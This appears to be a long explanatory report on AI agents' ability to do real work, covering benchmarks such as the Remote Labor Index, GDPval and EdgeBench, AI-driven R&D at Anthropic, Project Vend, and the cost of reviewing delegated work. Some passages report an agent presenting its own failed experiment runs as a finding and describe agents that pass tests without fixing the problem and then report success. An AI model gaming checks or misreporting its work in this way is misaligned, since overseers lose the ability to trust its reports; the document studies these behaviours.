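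Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, that Anthropic weights tasks by the human time they take, and that Claude provides some of the ratings. The 26% is a share of the work, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still 0%.

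METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest outside examination of the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure was 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called that judgment substantially uncertain.

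METR's estimate covers progress on well-specified tasks, so it is narrower than the summary in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year ago. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the capabilities index that Naam's critics question, and it doesn't measure how often Claude finishes what Anthropic's employees ask for.

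Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible commercial reason, and METR had the right to disclose that the redactions existed. But outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This matters because the two organizations disagree on at least one point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

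People have drawn different conclusions from the two companies' disclosures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's assessment as a sign that full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors, could be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. Naam reads OpenAI's data as a sign that progress on real work is far slower than forecasters think, and calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible. Both could be right about the data they discuss, because models can improve twice as fast on well-specified tasks while researchers still have to step in on the rest. Whether Mowshowitz's extrapolation holds depends on how much of AI research still needs researchers to step in.

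### How long does Claude Code run before it stops?

Anthropic has been more open about its customers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzes how people use Claude Code. It measures "turns", which begin when Claude starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people came back from the holidays with different projects.

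Experienced users interrupted Claude more often than beginners did, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They also let Claude act without asking permission in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, so the interruptions don't seem to be a sign of declining trust. Beginners tend to approve each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something needs correcting.

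An intervention doesn't always mean that the agent was failing. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, classified by Claude, these were the most common reasons:

| Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue by themselves | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
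| They had changed their minds about what they wanted | 5% |

Many of these people might have received a usable result if they had waited. If OpenAI's researchers also interrupt agents early, the company's unassisted completion rates understate what agents could finish alone. Benchmark runs avoid this problem because nobody interrupts them.

Claude also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. In the calendar library, it might ask whether to use an outside package, which could keep the maintainer from having to reject the patch later. Counting every human reply as a failure of autonomy would penalize the agent for asking.

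Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic employees intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. This suggests that users' habits were limiting how long the agents worked. The argument is reasonable, but turn lengths don't measure the quality of the work. Even in October, eight months after Anthropic's study, OpenAI's agents needed help or failed on more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, so many of the users who watched their agents closely in February were probably right to do so.

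## Can agents deliver whole projects outside software?

AI companies have trained their models heavily on code, so agents should do best at software. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on other kinds of work in *Remote Labor Index* (RLI). They bought finished projects from freelancers and gave AI agents the same assignments. The index contains 240 projects in 23 kinds of work, including video, 3D modeling, architecture and audio. The freelancers reported a median time of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200 per project. A few projects took over 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

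### Three bathrooms and six furniture plans

In one project, a client wants to redo a bathroom and furnish an apartment. The agent receives a written brief, a scan of the official floor plan, photographs of the bathroom and extra measurements. It has to design three versions of the bathroom, each with a wall-hung toilet in the position marked on the plan. For each version, it must deliver samples of the finishes, a 3D model and at least three realistic images rendered from that model, including one from above.

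The client also wants six furniture layouts for the apartment. The agent has to choose one and add drawings for the lighting, the toilet installation, the electrical outlets and the floor finishes. The official plan is in meters, but the layouts have to give the main dimensions in feet and inches. The human designer reported spending 22 hours on all this, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

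The agent gets the brief once and is told not to ask questions. Three trained judges then have about 20 minutes each to compare its files with the freelancer's. The agent passes if most of the judges decide that a reasonable client would accept its files as the commissioned work and that the files meet the brief at least as well as the freelancer's do. The agent may leave out something minor if the freelancer did too. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

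The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but two judges who each rejected 97% of the work at random would agree about as often. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every deliverable that had passed, and they re-judged 50 random cases and found no wrongful rejections. However, a sample that small can't rule out a wrongful rejection rate of up to 5.8%, which is more than twice the best score at launch.

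### From 2.5% to 41.3% in a year

The mid-2026 scores in this table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which doesn't include a score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

| Date | System | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
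| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Part of the rise comes from giving agents more resources. At launch, some agents had only an hour per project by default, and the average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate. By mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose output cost more. A second agent also criticized each draft as a demanding client would.

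Better conditions can't explain all of the rise in scores. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 already had much more time and software than the models tested at launch, and it still scored only 4%. In the mid-2026 round, Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of set-up, though Fable 5 had the larger budget.

Better vision may explain some of the latest jump on RLI. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's scores for reading charts rose from 44.8% to 73.4%, while the score on AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work, rose only from 61.5% to 66.1%. RLI has far more projects than AA-Briefcase that require an agent to judge how something looks.

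The automation rate counts a small job the same as a $10,000 one. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects at launch, but those projects were worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2%. Fable 5.2's 41.3% may therefore represent more or less than 41.3% of the total value.

### Which failures have gone away?

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons from about 400 evaluations at launch. One deliverable could have several problems.

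| Problem | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Many of the mistakes were crude. Agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, drew childlike pictures out of basic shapes, and produced views of a house that didn't match each other. The successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and interactive charts.

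By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety was describing subtler problems. In the apartment project, the newer models drew more accurate floor plans, and GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom. But it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model. The 3D model was misshapen and had no surface materials, so anyone working from it would have had to start again.

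Another client wanted an existing engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was far better than earlier attempts, but on close inspection the prongs holding the stone were rounded and carelessly drawn. The center judged that no client would accept Fable 5's ring, its bathroom project or its animated advertisement as finished work. It gave examples but no new percentages, so it is unclear how much rarer the crude failures have become.

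Subtler mistakes are also harder to catch. The center built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. On newer ones, it was much too generous:

| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Exposing the bathroom picture required opening the 3D file in the right program and inspecting the shapes, which agents are still bad at. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress. But anyone who commissions this kind of work from an agent still needs a person who can use the software.

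### How can one model score both 71% and 2.5%?

The same models do far better on *GDPval*, a test from OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own work in 44 occupations. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a possible client. The AI receives the client's request and a price list, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and returns a spreadsheet.

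An expert in the same occupation then compares the AI's work with a human professional's without being told which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%. OpenAI published no GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*, 2026).

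The standard GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on RLI. Much of the difference comes from the kind of work each tests. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, delivered as text or office files, while RLI has more video, design and 3D modeling. RLI also excluded content writing because AI could already do many of those jobs, which lowered its scores.

Project length, which Brand and Burnham also mention, probably matters less than it seems. The average project took a person 29 hours on RLI and 7 on GDPval, but the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on RLI projects that took people longer. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. For the same reason, the center concluded that METR's time horizons don't work for RLI.

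The scores also mean different things. On GDPval, a second professional as good as the first would win or tie at least half the time, so 50% is roughly human level. A win doesn't guarantee that an employer could use the work, because the expert only has to prefer it to the alternative. RLI requires work that a client would accept, but Mazeika and colleagues didn't have a second freelancer repeat each job, so we don't know what a person would score. METR's reviewers accepted only 68% of human-written code that had already been merged. If freelancers passed RLI at the same rate, Fable 5.2's 41.3% would be about 61% of the human level.

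Patwardhan and colleagues found that prompting an agent to check its own work helped. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, which disappeared when the researchers prompted it to check its files, including by converting them to images. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%, and an agent can look at a bad slide without recognizing what is wrong with it.

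### Two-thirds of the requirements, and no finished job

Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against the requirements they would set for a human colleague. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these on average. Yet Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that they would have rejected the work on every task, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it, so the score would be zero if only finished jobs counted.

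In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It reported those failures as an important finding about the models, and an editor who read only the write-up could easily have believed the claim. Fable 5.1, when asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, included so much information that the chart was hard to read, while the human designer's was simple.

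Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the newest models still fell short of the standard for an employee.

### Claude runs a shop

Running a business requires good decisions week after week, and one bad decision can affect everything that follows. In spring 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was little more than a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payments. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

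The shop lost money. Claude stocked tungsten cubes after an employee asked for one, then sold them at a loss. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers.

Later that year, newer Claude models ran the shop with better tools, including records of what each item had cost. They also had to check prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. Loss-making weeks became rare, so part of the original problem was that Claude had been working without these ordinary business procedures.

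But people could still talk the agents into bad ideas. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions at a fixed price for delivery months later. The agents liked the plan until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. The agents also proposed hiring a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. People still had to move the goods and catch mistakes like these.

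Those models are now old. A newer test, ORGWorld, puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their duties change and they must follow an organization's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the other models completed less than 20%. If each day were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a workweek about 16% of the time.

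### When the client can answer back

Project Vend's customers could talk to the agent, but RLI and GDPval involve no conversation with a client. RLI excludes work that inherently requires working with clients or in a team. GDPval's tasks contain all the necessary background, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less of it. Real clients may not be able to give a complete brief, since people often don't know what kind of bathroom they want until they have seen a few. An agent that does well with a complete brief could do much worse with such a client.

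The agents are also at a disadvantage because they can't discuss the work with the client, as they were when METR's maintainers reviewed their patches without such a discussion. One comment about the prongs might have been enough to make Fable 5's ring acceptable. RLI's critic agent supplies some of this feedback, but it doesn't know the client's taste any better than the agent doing the work. The scores could therefore understate how well agents would do for a patient client with a clear idea, and overstate how well they would do for one who sends two vague sentences and expects finished work.

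Even a perfect score would cover only part of most jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. But he points out that in most jobs, using a computer is one task among many.

RLI's judges don't have to use the work they evaluate, either. They spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each evaluation, and the benchmark excludes work whose quality takes time to show, such as improving a website's position in search results. A misplaced toilet may look fine in a picture and go unnoticed until the plumber arrives. A freelancer who made that mistake might have to redo the drawings or return the fee, but when an agent makes it, whoever used the work bears the cost. The apartment brief requires the contractor to verify all measurements on site, whether the designer is a human or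 an AI.

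## Why do models that solve hard mathematics fail at ordinary jobs?

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that AI agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance. METR thought agents struggled more with stringing many actions together than with the knowledge or skill each step required.

Mistakes that pile up over many steps are probably only part of the explanation. If they were all of it, longer time horizons should have fixed the problem. The best horizons have grown from about an hour to about a week, but the travel planners tested in 2026 still got many trips wrong.

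### Training favors work that a computer can check

AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can mark the answers. Suppose a model attempts the calendar bug 16 times during training, and two of its patches pass the Berlin test. The training program then makes the model more likely to do what it did in those two attempts. Repeating this for thousands of bugs takes only computing time. Mathematics in Lean suits the method even better, because the checker almost never accepts a wrong proof. Newsroom America cites choosing a new research direction as an example of work that doesn't suit the method. It may be years before anyone knows whether the choice was good.

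Epoch AI found that progress in programming and mathematics has accelerated recently, which fits this explanation. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where models have no external tools, and suggests that this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that set-up. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

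The same mechanism inflates benchmark scores. In its January note, METR pointed out that any task a program can grade can also become a training exercise. AI companies train their models on huge numbers of these exercises. To build an automatically graded test that doesn't overstate performance at work, a benchmark maker would have to create more realistic exercises than the companies do, which is hard. Naam adds that the need for mechanical grading pushes benchmark makers toward clearly defined tasks.

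The best objection is that models have also improved quickly at work that no program can grade. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, where human judges decide what passes, rose sharply within about a year. Skills that models learn from checkable work may carry over to other work, or companies may have found other ways to reward good answers. Either way, automatic checking better explains why models improved first at mathematics and coding than why they should keep lagging at everything else.

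### Requests leave out what colleagues already know

A mathematical conjecture needs unusually little context. The Riemann hypothesis means the same thing to everyone, and a proof is right or wrong regardless of what the mathematician's colleagues prefer. Most jobs need more context. METR makes its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to both agents and human testers, but notes that real work usually draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the existing code. The calendar library's rule against outside packages is an example of such context.

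People also struggle with unfamiliar work. On METR's own code, agents performed about as well as contractors, who were much slower than the maintainers. So an agent may be like a capable new hire on their first morning. Most people would do badly at their neighbor's job if they got one message of instructions and couldn't ask questions.

But agents also fail when they have the facts they need. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives an example from tax work. A client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether completing the sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. Homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax if they have lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly told Anna that she would meet this requirement on either date.

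The agent didn't tell her that she would stop qualifying for the tax break around the end of August 2027. If the January sale fell through and she took eight months to find another buyer, she could lose it. The agent had her move-out date and had just applied the rule, so it had all the context it needed. It answered the question but missed the related problem that a good accountant would have mentioned.

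This is one case, chosen by a company that sells training services to AI developers, and it doesn't show how often agents make such omissions. The simulated bank in τ-Knowledge provides broader evidence, because the best model at launch failed most of the tasks even when it had the right documents. Missing context causes some failures, but an agent that has the context can still overlook what matters in it.

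### Agents forget what they learned on the last job

A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, which are billions of numbers that normally stay fixed while people use it. During a job, the agent works from its context window, the text the model can take into account at one time, which includes the instructions, the files it has opened and the results so far. When the window fills up, the software around the model condenses the older material and can lose details. After the job, the agent keeps only what it or somebody else has saved in notes.

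A human newcomer who adds an outside package to the calendar library will remember that the maintainers objected, but an agent without notes could make the same mistake every week.

ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (July 2026) tests how well agents learn during a single long job. It has 134 tasks in six areas: science and machine learning, software, optimization, professional work such as finance and law, formal mathematics, and games. The tasks take human experts an estimated 57.2 hours on average and up to 320. Agents can work on each task for at least 12 hours.

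The agents can get feedback by running their own tests as often as they like, or by submitting their work to a separate judge that marks it against hidden cases or criteria. The judge's feedback is slower, because agents may have to wait in a queue or between submissions, but they can keep working in the meantime. On many of the professional tasks, the judge's comments imitate several rounds of client review.

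ByteDance's researchers ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, three times on every task. They found that the average score S after t hours follows this curve closely:

S = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the score the agent would approach with unlimited time, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that, and β controls how sharply the score rises around t_mid. The score curve rises as the agent gets more time, mirroring METR's success curve, which falls as tasks get longer.

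Suppose an agent has a ceiling of 60 points, reaches half of it after two hours, and has a β of 1:

| Time spent | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 30 |
| 4 hours | 40 |
| 12 hours | 51 |
| 24 hours | 55 |

The score rises 30 points in the first two hours but only four in the last 12. An agent can learn from feedback and still level off well short of a finished job.

The real curves were regular enough that a fit to the first 6.5 hours predicted average scores for the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point. Such predictions work only for averages over many tasks. On individual tasks, scores could stay flat for hours and then jump, so a manager who gives an agent a single job can't use the curve to decide when to stop waiting.

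In these experiments, one continuous run did better than several separate attempts started from scratch. Agents also retained more with a longer context window. Both results support the idea that agents do worse when they lose the record of what they have tried.

However, *EdgeBench* also suggests that the problem may be temporary. Among models released since September 2025, learning speed has doubled roughly every three months. If that continued for a year, an agent that now needs a full day to learn how a project works would need an hour and a half. Starting afresh on every job would then matter much less. Agents can also save notes for the next job, although an agent that relies on a mistaken note will repeat the mistake.

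These results are weak evidence of whether agents can learn from one job to the next, because the agents learn within a single task. The judge also makes the task easier than real work. It responds during the run, whereas the complaint about the calendar fix came a week after the release. The researchers also count the best score so far, so an agent loses nothing if it improves its work and then spoils it, but without a judge somebody would have to know which version to keep.

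### Judgment is hard to learn when feedback is slow or unclear

People develop judgment partly by seeing how their decisions turn out. This is hard when the outcome takes years or depends on many other things, and training a model to make such decisions is hard for the same reasons.

Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks of this kind in METR's November update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems for METR's research, and METR's staff scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

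Models did worse than people at scoring the arguments, according to Newsroom America. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier.

These results are consistent if the bar is lower than the standard for actual use. Faisal describes the rejected designs as not good enough for METR to use, and a design can be competent without being one that a researcher would choose to build. Similarly, METR's maintainers rejected many patches that they considered close to mergeable. Neither news account includes the exact bar the staff set, so it isn't clear how much work the best designs still needed. The lack of usable designs matters more for deciding whether to let an agent design evaluations by itself, while the improvement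 over the year matters more for a forecast.

It is also unclear how much of the failure was poor judgment. METR's employees know which evaluations they already have and what they need next, and a model may not. Neither account gives a score for evaluations designed by people, and METR's staff might turn down many of those too. METR had only a few judgment tasks, which makes future progress hard to predict. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", as Faisal reports.

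In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) looked separately at two parts of research judgment, choosing a question and designing a study to answer it. They asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of American politics, 15 times each. They also gave the models summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist, as examples of good taste.

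PhD candidates and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without being told which were which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach them more about something important.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Nearly all the models released in 2026 did better than Snyder on design, but most still did worse on the choice of question. One possible reason is that researchers know many of the ways a design can go wrong. For example, a study that compares states with and without a policy may just pick up other differences between those states. Researchers have no similar list for judging whether a question is important.

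Hall and Myers acknowledge that there may be no clear standard for a model to meet, because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. But if the graders had chosen at random, the models would have won about half of the comparisons, and they won fewer. The human graders must have shared some preference, unless the result came mainly from the AI graders. Hall and Myers also wonder whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. This seems unlikely to explain the result because the grading was blind, though some graders may have recognized the style of AI writing.

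The design result also needs some caution, because nobody carried out the proposed studies and condensing Snyder's papers may have removed details that made them convincing. Still, models clearly improved at a kind of judgment that no simple program can grade.

Hall and Myers also cite an analysis in which P-Zero contends that AI's "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds a human expert baseline. The analysis covers AI research, where experiments often produce results within hours or days. If the analysis is right, it fits the idea that judgment improves fastest where feedback is quick.

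### Agents misjudge their own work

When a program grades a model's answers, training rewards any answer that passes. If a patch passes the Berlin test by adding an hour only where the library prints its list, training reinforces it as strongly as a proper fix. The model may learn to pass the test without fixing the problem it was meant to check, and then report success because the test passed.

GPT-6 Astra did something similar in Epoch's trial when it presented failed runs of its own experiment as an important finding about other models. METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to catch runs that tricked the grader. *EdgeBench* keeps its hidden tests in a separate environment that the agent can't open. These precautions show that the testers expect agents to exploit a grader if they can, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

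METR's philosophy task is also relevant, because an agent that is worse than people at judging other people's arguments will probably have trouble judging its own.

The main objection is that agents don't need to judge their own work well if something else can check it. Programmers overlook their own mistakes too, which is one reason they review each other's code. *EdgeBench*'s judge can expose faults that an agent's own tests missed, and the agent can then fix them. But many jobs have no such judge, and a second AI model isn't always a good substitute. The AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, for example, rated work far too highly.

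### Does Moravec's paradox apply to office work?

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving require an enormous amount of processing, but feel effortless to us because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine them. Abstract reasoning is much more recent and feels hard mostly because we aren't very good at it.

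Some failures in office and design work fit this explanation. Noticing that a 3D model of a bathroom is misshapen depends on vision. Guessing what a client meant by a vague message depends on social skills that people start learning as babies and rarely write down. *EdgeBench* leaves out tasks that are hard mainly because of what the agent has to see, so its results don't cover the part of office work where the paradox applies best.

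But evolution can't explain most of the other failures. Nobody is born knowing the calendar library's rule about outside packages, and an excellent programmer who hadn't been told about it would break it too. Tax law is abstract, and people learn it as adults, yet an agent that applied the law correctly still missed Anna's deadline. The paradox also doesn't mean that tasks that are easy for people will stay hard for AI. Software learned to recognize birds once researchers had enough labeled photos and computing power.

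For office work, it is more useful to know whether a task's requirements are written down and whether someone can quickly check the result than to know how hard the task is. A proof in Lean meets both conditions, but a manager's request often does not, even when it sounds simple.

### Do agents need new methods, or just better context?

One possible explanation for the gap is that agents lack basic abilities, such as retaining what they learn or judging unfamiliar situations well, and that more of the same training won't give them these abilities. Sotala used a sliding puzzle and other simple tasks to argue something similar. In the original post, Sotala gave a 70% chance that reasoning models would not solve the problem, but lowered this to at most 30% after discussing it with readers.

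The other interpretation is that agents already have most of the abilities they need but lack the context and tools that an employee has, and that each new model copes better. The two interpretations predict different things:

| What to measure | If agents need new methods | If agents need context and tools | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model with better information | Many failures remain | Most failures disappear | Mixed: more context helped on *EdgeBench*, but the right documents were not enough for the simulated bank |
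| Newer models on work that no program can mark | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress on the Remote Labor Index and on study designs, less on research questions |
| Benchmark horizons compared with those at work | The gap stays or widens | The gap shrinks | The gap widened |

Agents can become more useful even as benchmarks become more misleading, because the gap between benchmark results and work is a ratio of two time horizons. If benchmark horizons grow tenfold while horizons at work grow threefold, the ratio more than triples even though agents are finishing longer jobs than before. Naam argues that the gap is growing every month, and Faisal summarizes the finding as a rough tripling since June. This widening is the best evidence against the idea that the problem shrinks with each model, but OpenAI's agents did finish a larger share of their tasks without help in October than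 in March.

On the whole, the evidence favors the more optimistic interpretation of progress, because newer models have improved quickly even at work that is hard to check. But it doesn't support the claim that agents lack only context and tools, because Anna's agent had the facts, and the models in Hall and Myers's study had 22 examples of good research questions.

Researchers could test whether missing context causes these failures by giving an agent the same 100 office jobs twice, first with only the request, then also with the relevant files, the history of earlier decisions and a colleague who answers questions. Experienced employees would mark both sets of work alongside work by people, without knowing who had done it. If the agent did nearly as well as the people once it had the extra help, missing context was the main problem. If it still missed things like Anna's deadline, the researchers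 could repeat the test with the next few models to see whether ordinary progress was fixing that too.

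## Does delegating to an agent save time once checking is counted?

An agent that fails on half of its attempts can still save work if people can instruct it and check its results quickly enough.

### The break-even point

Suppose a maintainer could fix the calendar bug alone in T minutes. Delegating the job takes i minutes for the instructions and r minutes to review the patch. The agent succeeds with probability p, and the maintainer catches every failure and redoes the job by hand. On average, delegation costs the maintainer this many minutes:

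i + r + (1 − p)T

That is less than T only when

i + r < pT

If a job takes an hour by hand and the agent succeeds half the time, delegating saves time only when instructions and review together take less than 30 minutes. A maintainer who spends five minutes on instructions and 15 on review, and redoes the failed jobs by hand, averages 50 minutes per job, a saving of 10. If review takes 30 minutes, the average rises to 65, five minutes longer than doing the job by hand.

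The limit also depends on who is delegating. A contractor who needs five hours to fix the same bug can spend up to 150 minutes on instructions and review before delegating stops saving time, although checking unfamiliar code also takes longer.

It is pessimistic to assume that the maintainer redoes every failure from scratch. If the maintainer can repair a bad patch in 20 minutes, the limit on checking time rises from 30 minutes to 50. METR's 2025 pilot suggested that repairs take about that long, a third of the time the original job takes, but only for patches that already passed the tests.

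Patwardhan and colleagues did a similar calculation for GDPval, in which an expert reviews the AI's draft and does the task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. Lijo (2026) goes through the numbers in *Counting the Bandages*. An expert needed 404 minutes to do the task alone and 109 to review a draft. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to write one, and graders preferred it to the human version 39% of the time. Delegating therefore saves time if drafting and review together take less than 0.39 × 404, or 158 minutes. They take about 114, so the expert saves 44 minutes on average and works 1.12 times as fast.

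Asking for new drafts until one is good enough raises the speedup to 1.39 times. That assumes each new draft has the same 39% chance of being good enough, which is optimistic because agents often fail the same task repeatedly. OpenAI's launch announcement described the models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, a figure based only on the model's working time. Even if every draft were perfect, an expert who spent 109 minutes reviewing each one would be at most 3.6 times as fast as without the model. The 109 minutes may be too high because it comes from graders who had to compare at least two pieces of work and explain their ranking.

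### What a missed error costs

Reviewers also miss things. Let d be the share of failures that the review catches, and c the minutes that somebody later spends on each one it misses. The average cost becomes

i + r + (1 − p)[dT + (1 − d)c]

This example uses the same one-hour job and assumes that the instructions take five minutes, the agent succeeds half the time, and the maintainer's own work has no errors.

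| | Time on the clock | Jobs with a missed error | Total if each costs 2 hours | Total if each costs 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 60 min | 0% | 60 min | 60 min |
| 15-minute review that catches 90% | 47 min | 5% | 53 min | 59 min |
| 5-minute review that catches 50% | 25 min | 25% | 55 min | 85 min |

The quick review appears to save the most time, partly because people don't redo work when they haven't noticed that it failed. In the calendar library, users with wrong reminders and the volunteer who has to answer them might spend the extra hours.

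Since c, the time lost to each error, is hard to know in advance, Lijo suggests calculating its break-even value by dividing the minutes saved per job by the extra errors per job. The quick review saves 35 minutes and lets through an error in every fourth job, so it saves time overall only if each error wastes less than 140 minutes. For the careful review, the break-even value is 260 minutes.

Lijo applies this to an experiment with management consultants. Those without AI got 84.5% of answers right and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes but got only 60% right. Using the AI was worthwhile only if someone could find and fix a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes, longer than the whole task took without AI. GPT-4 is an old model, and the researchers deliberately chose a task it did badly.

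### Why a better agent may get a worse review

Reviewers are more tempted to skim when an agent's patches are rarely bad. If half the patches are bad, a reviewer finds a problem in every second one on average, but if one in 50 is bad, the reviewer reads 49 good patches for each bad one.

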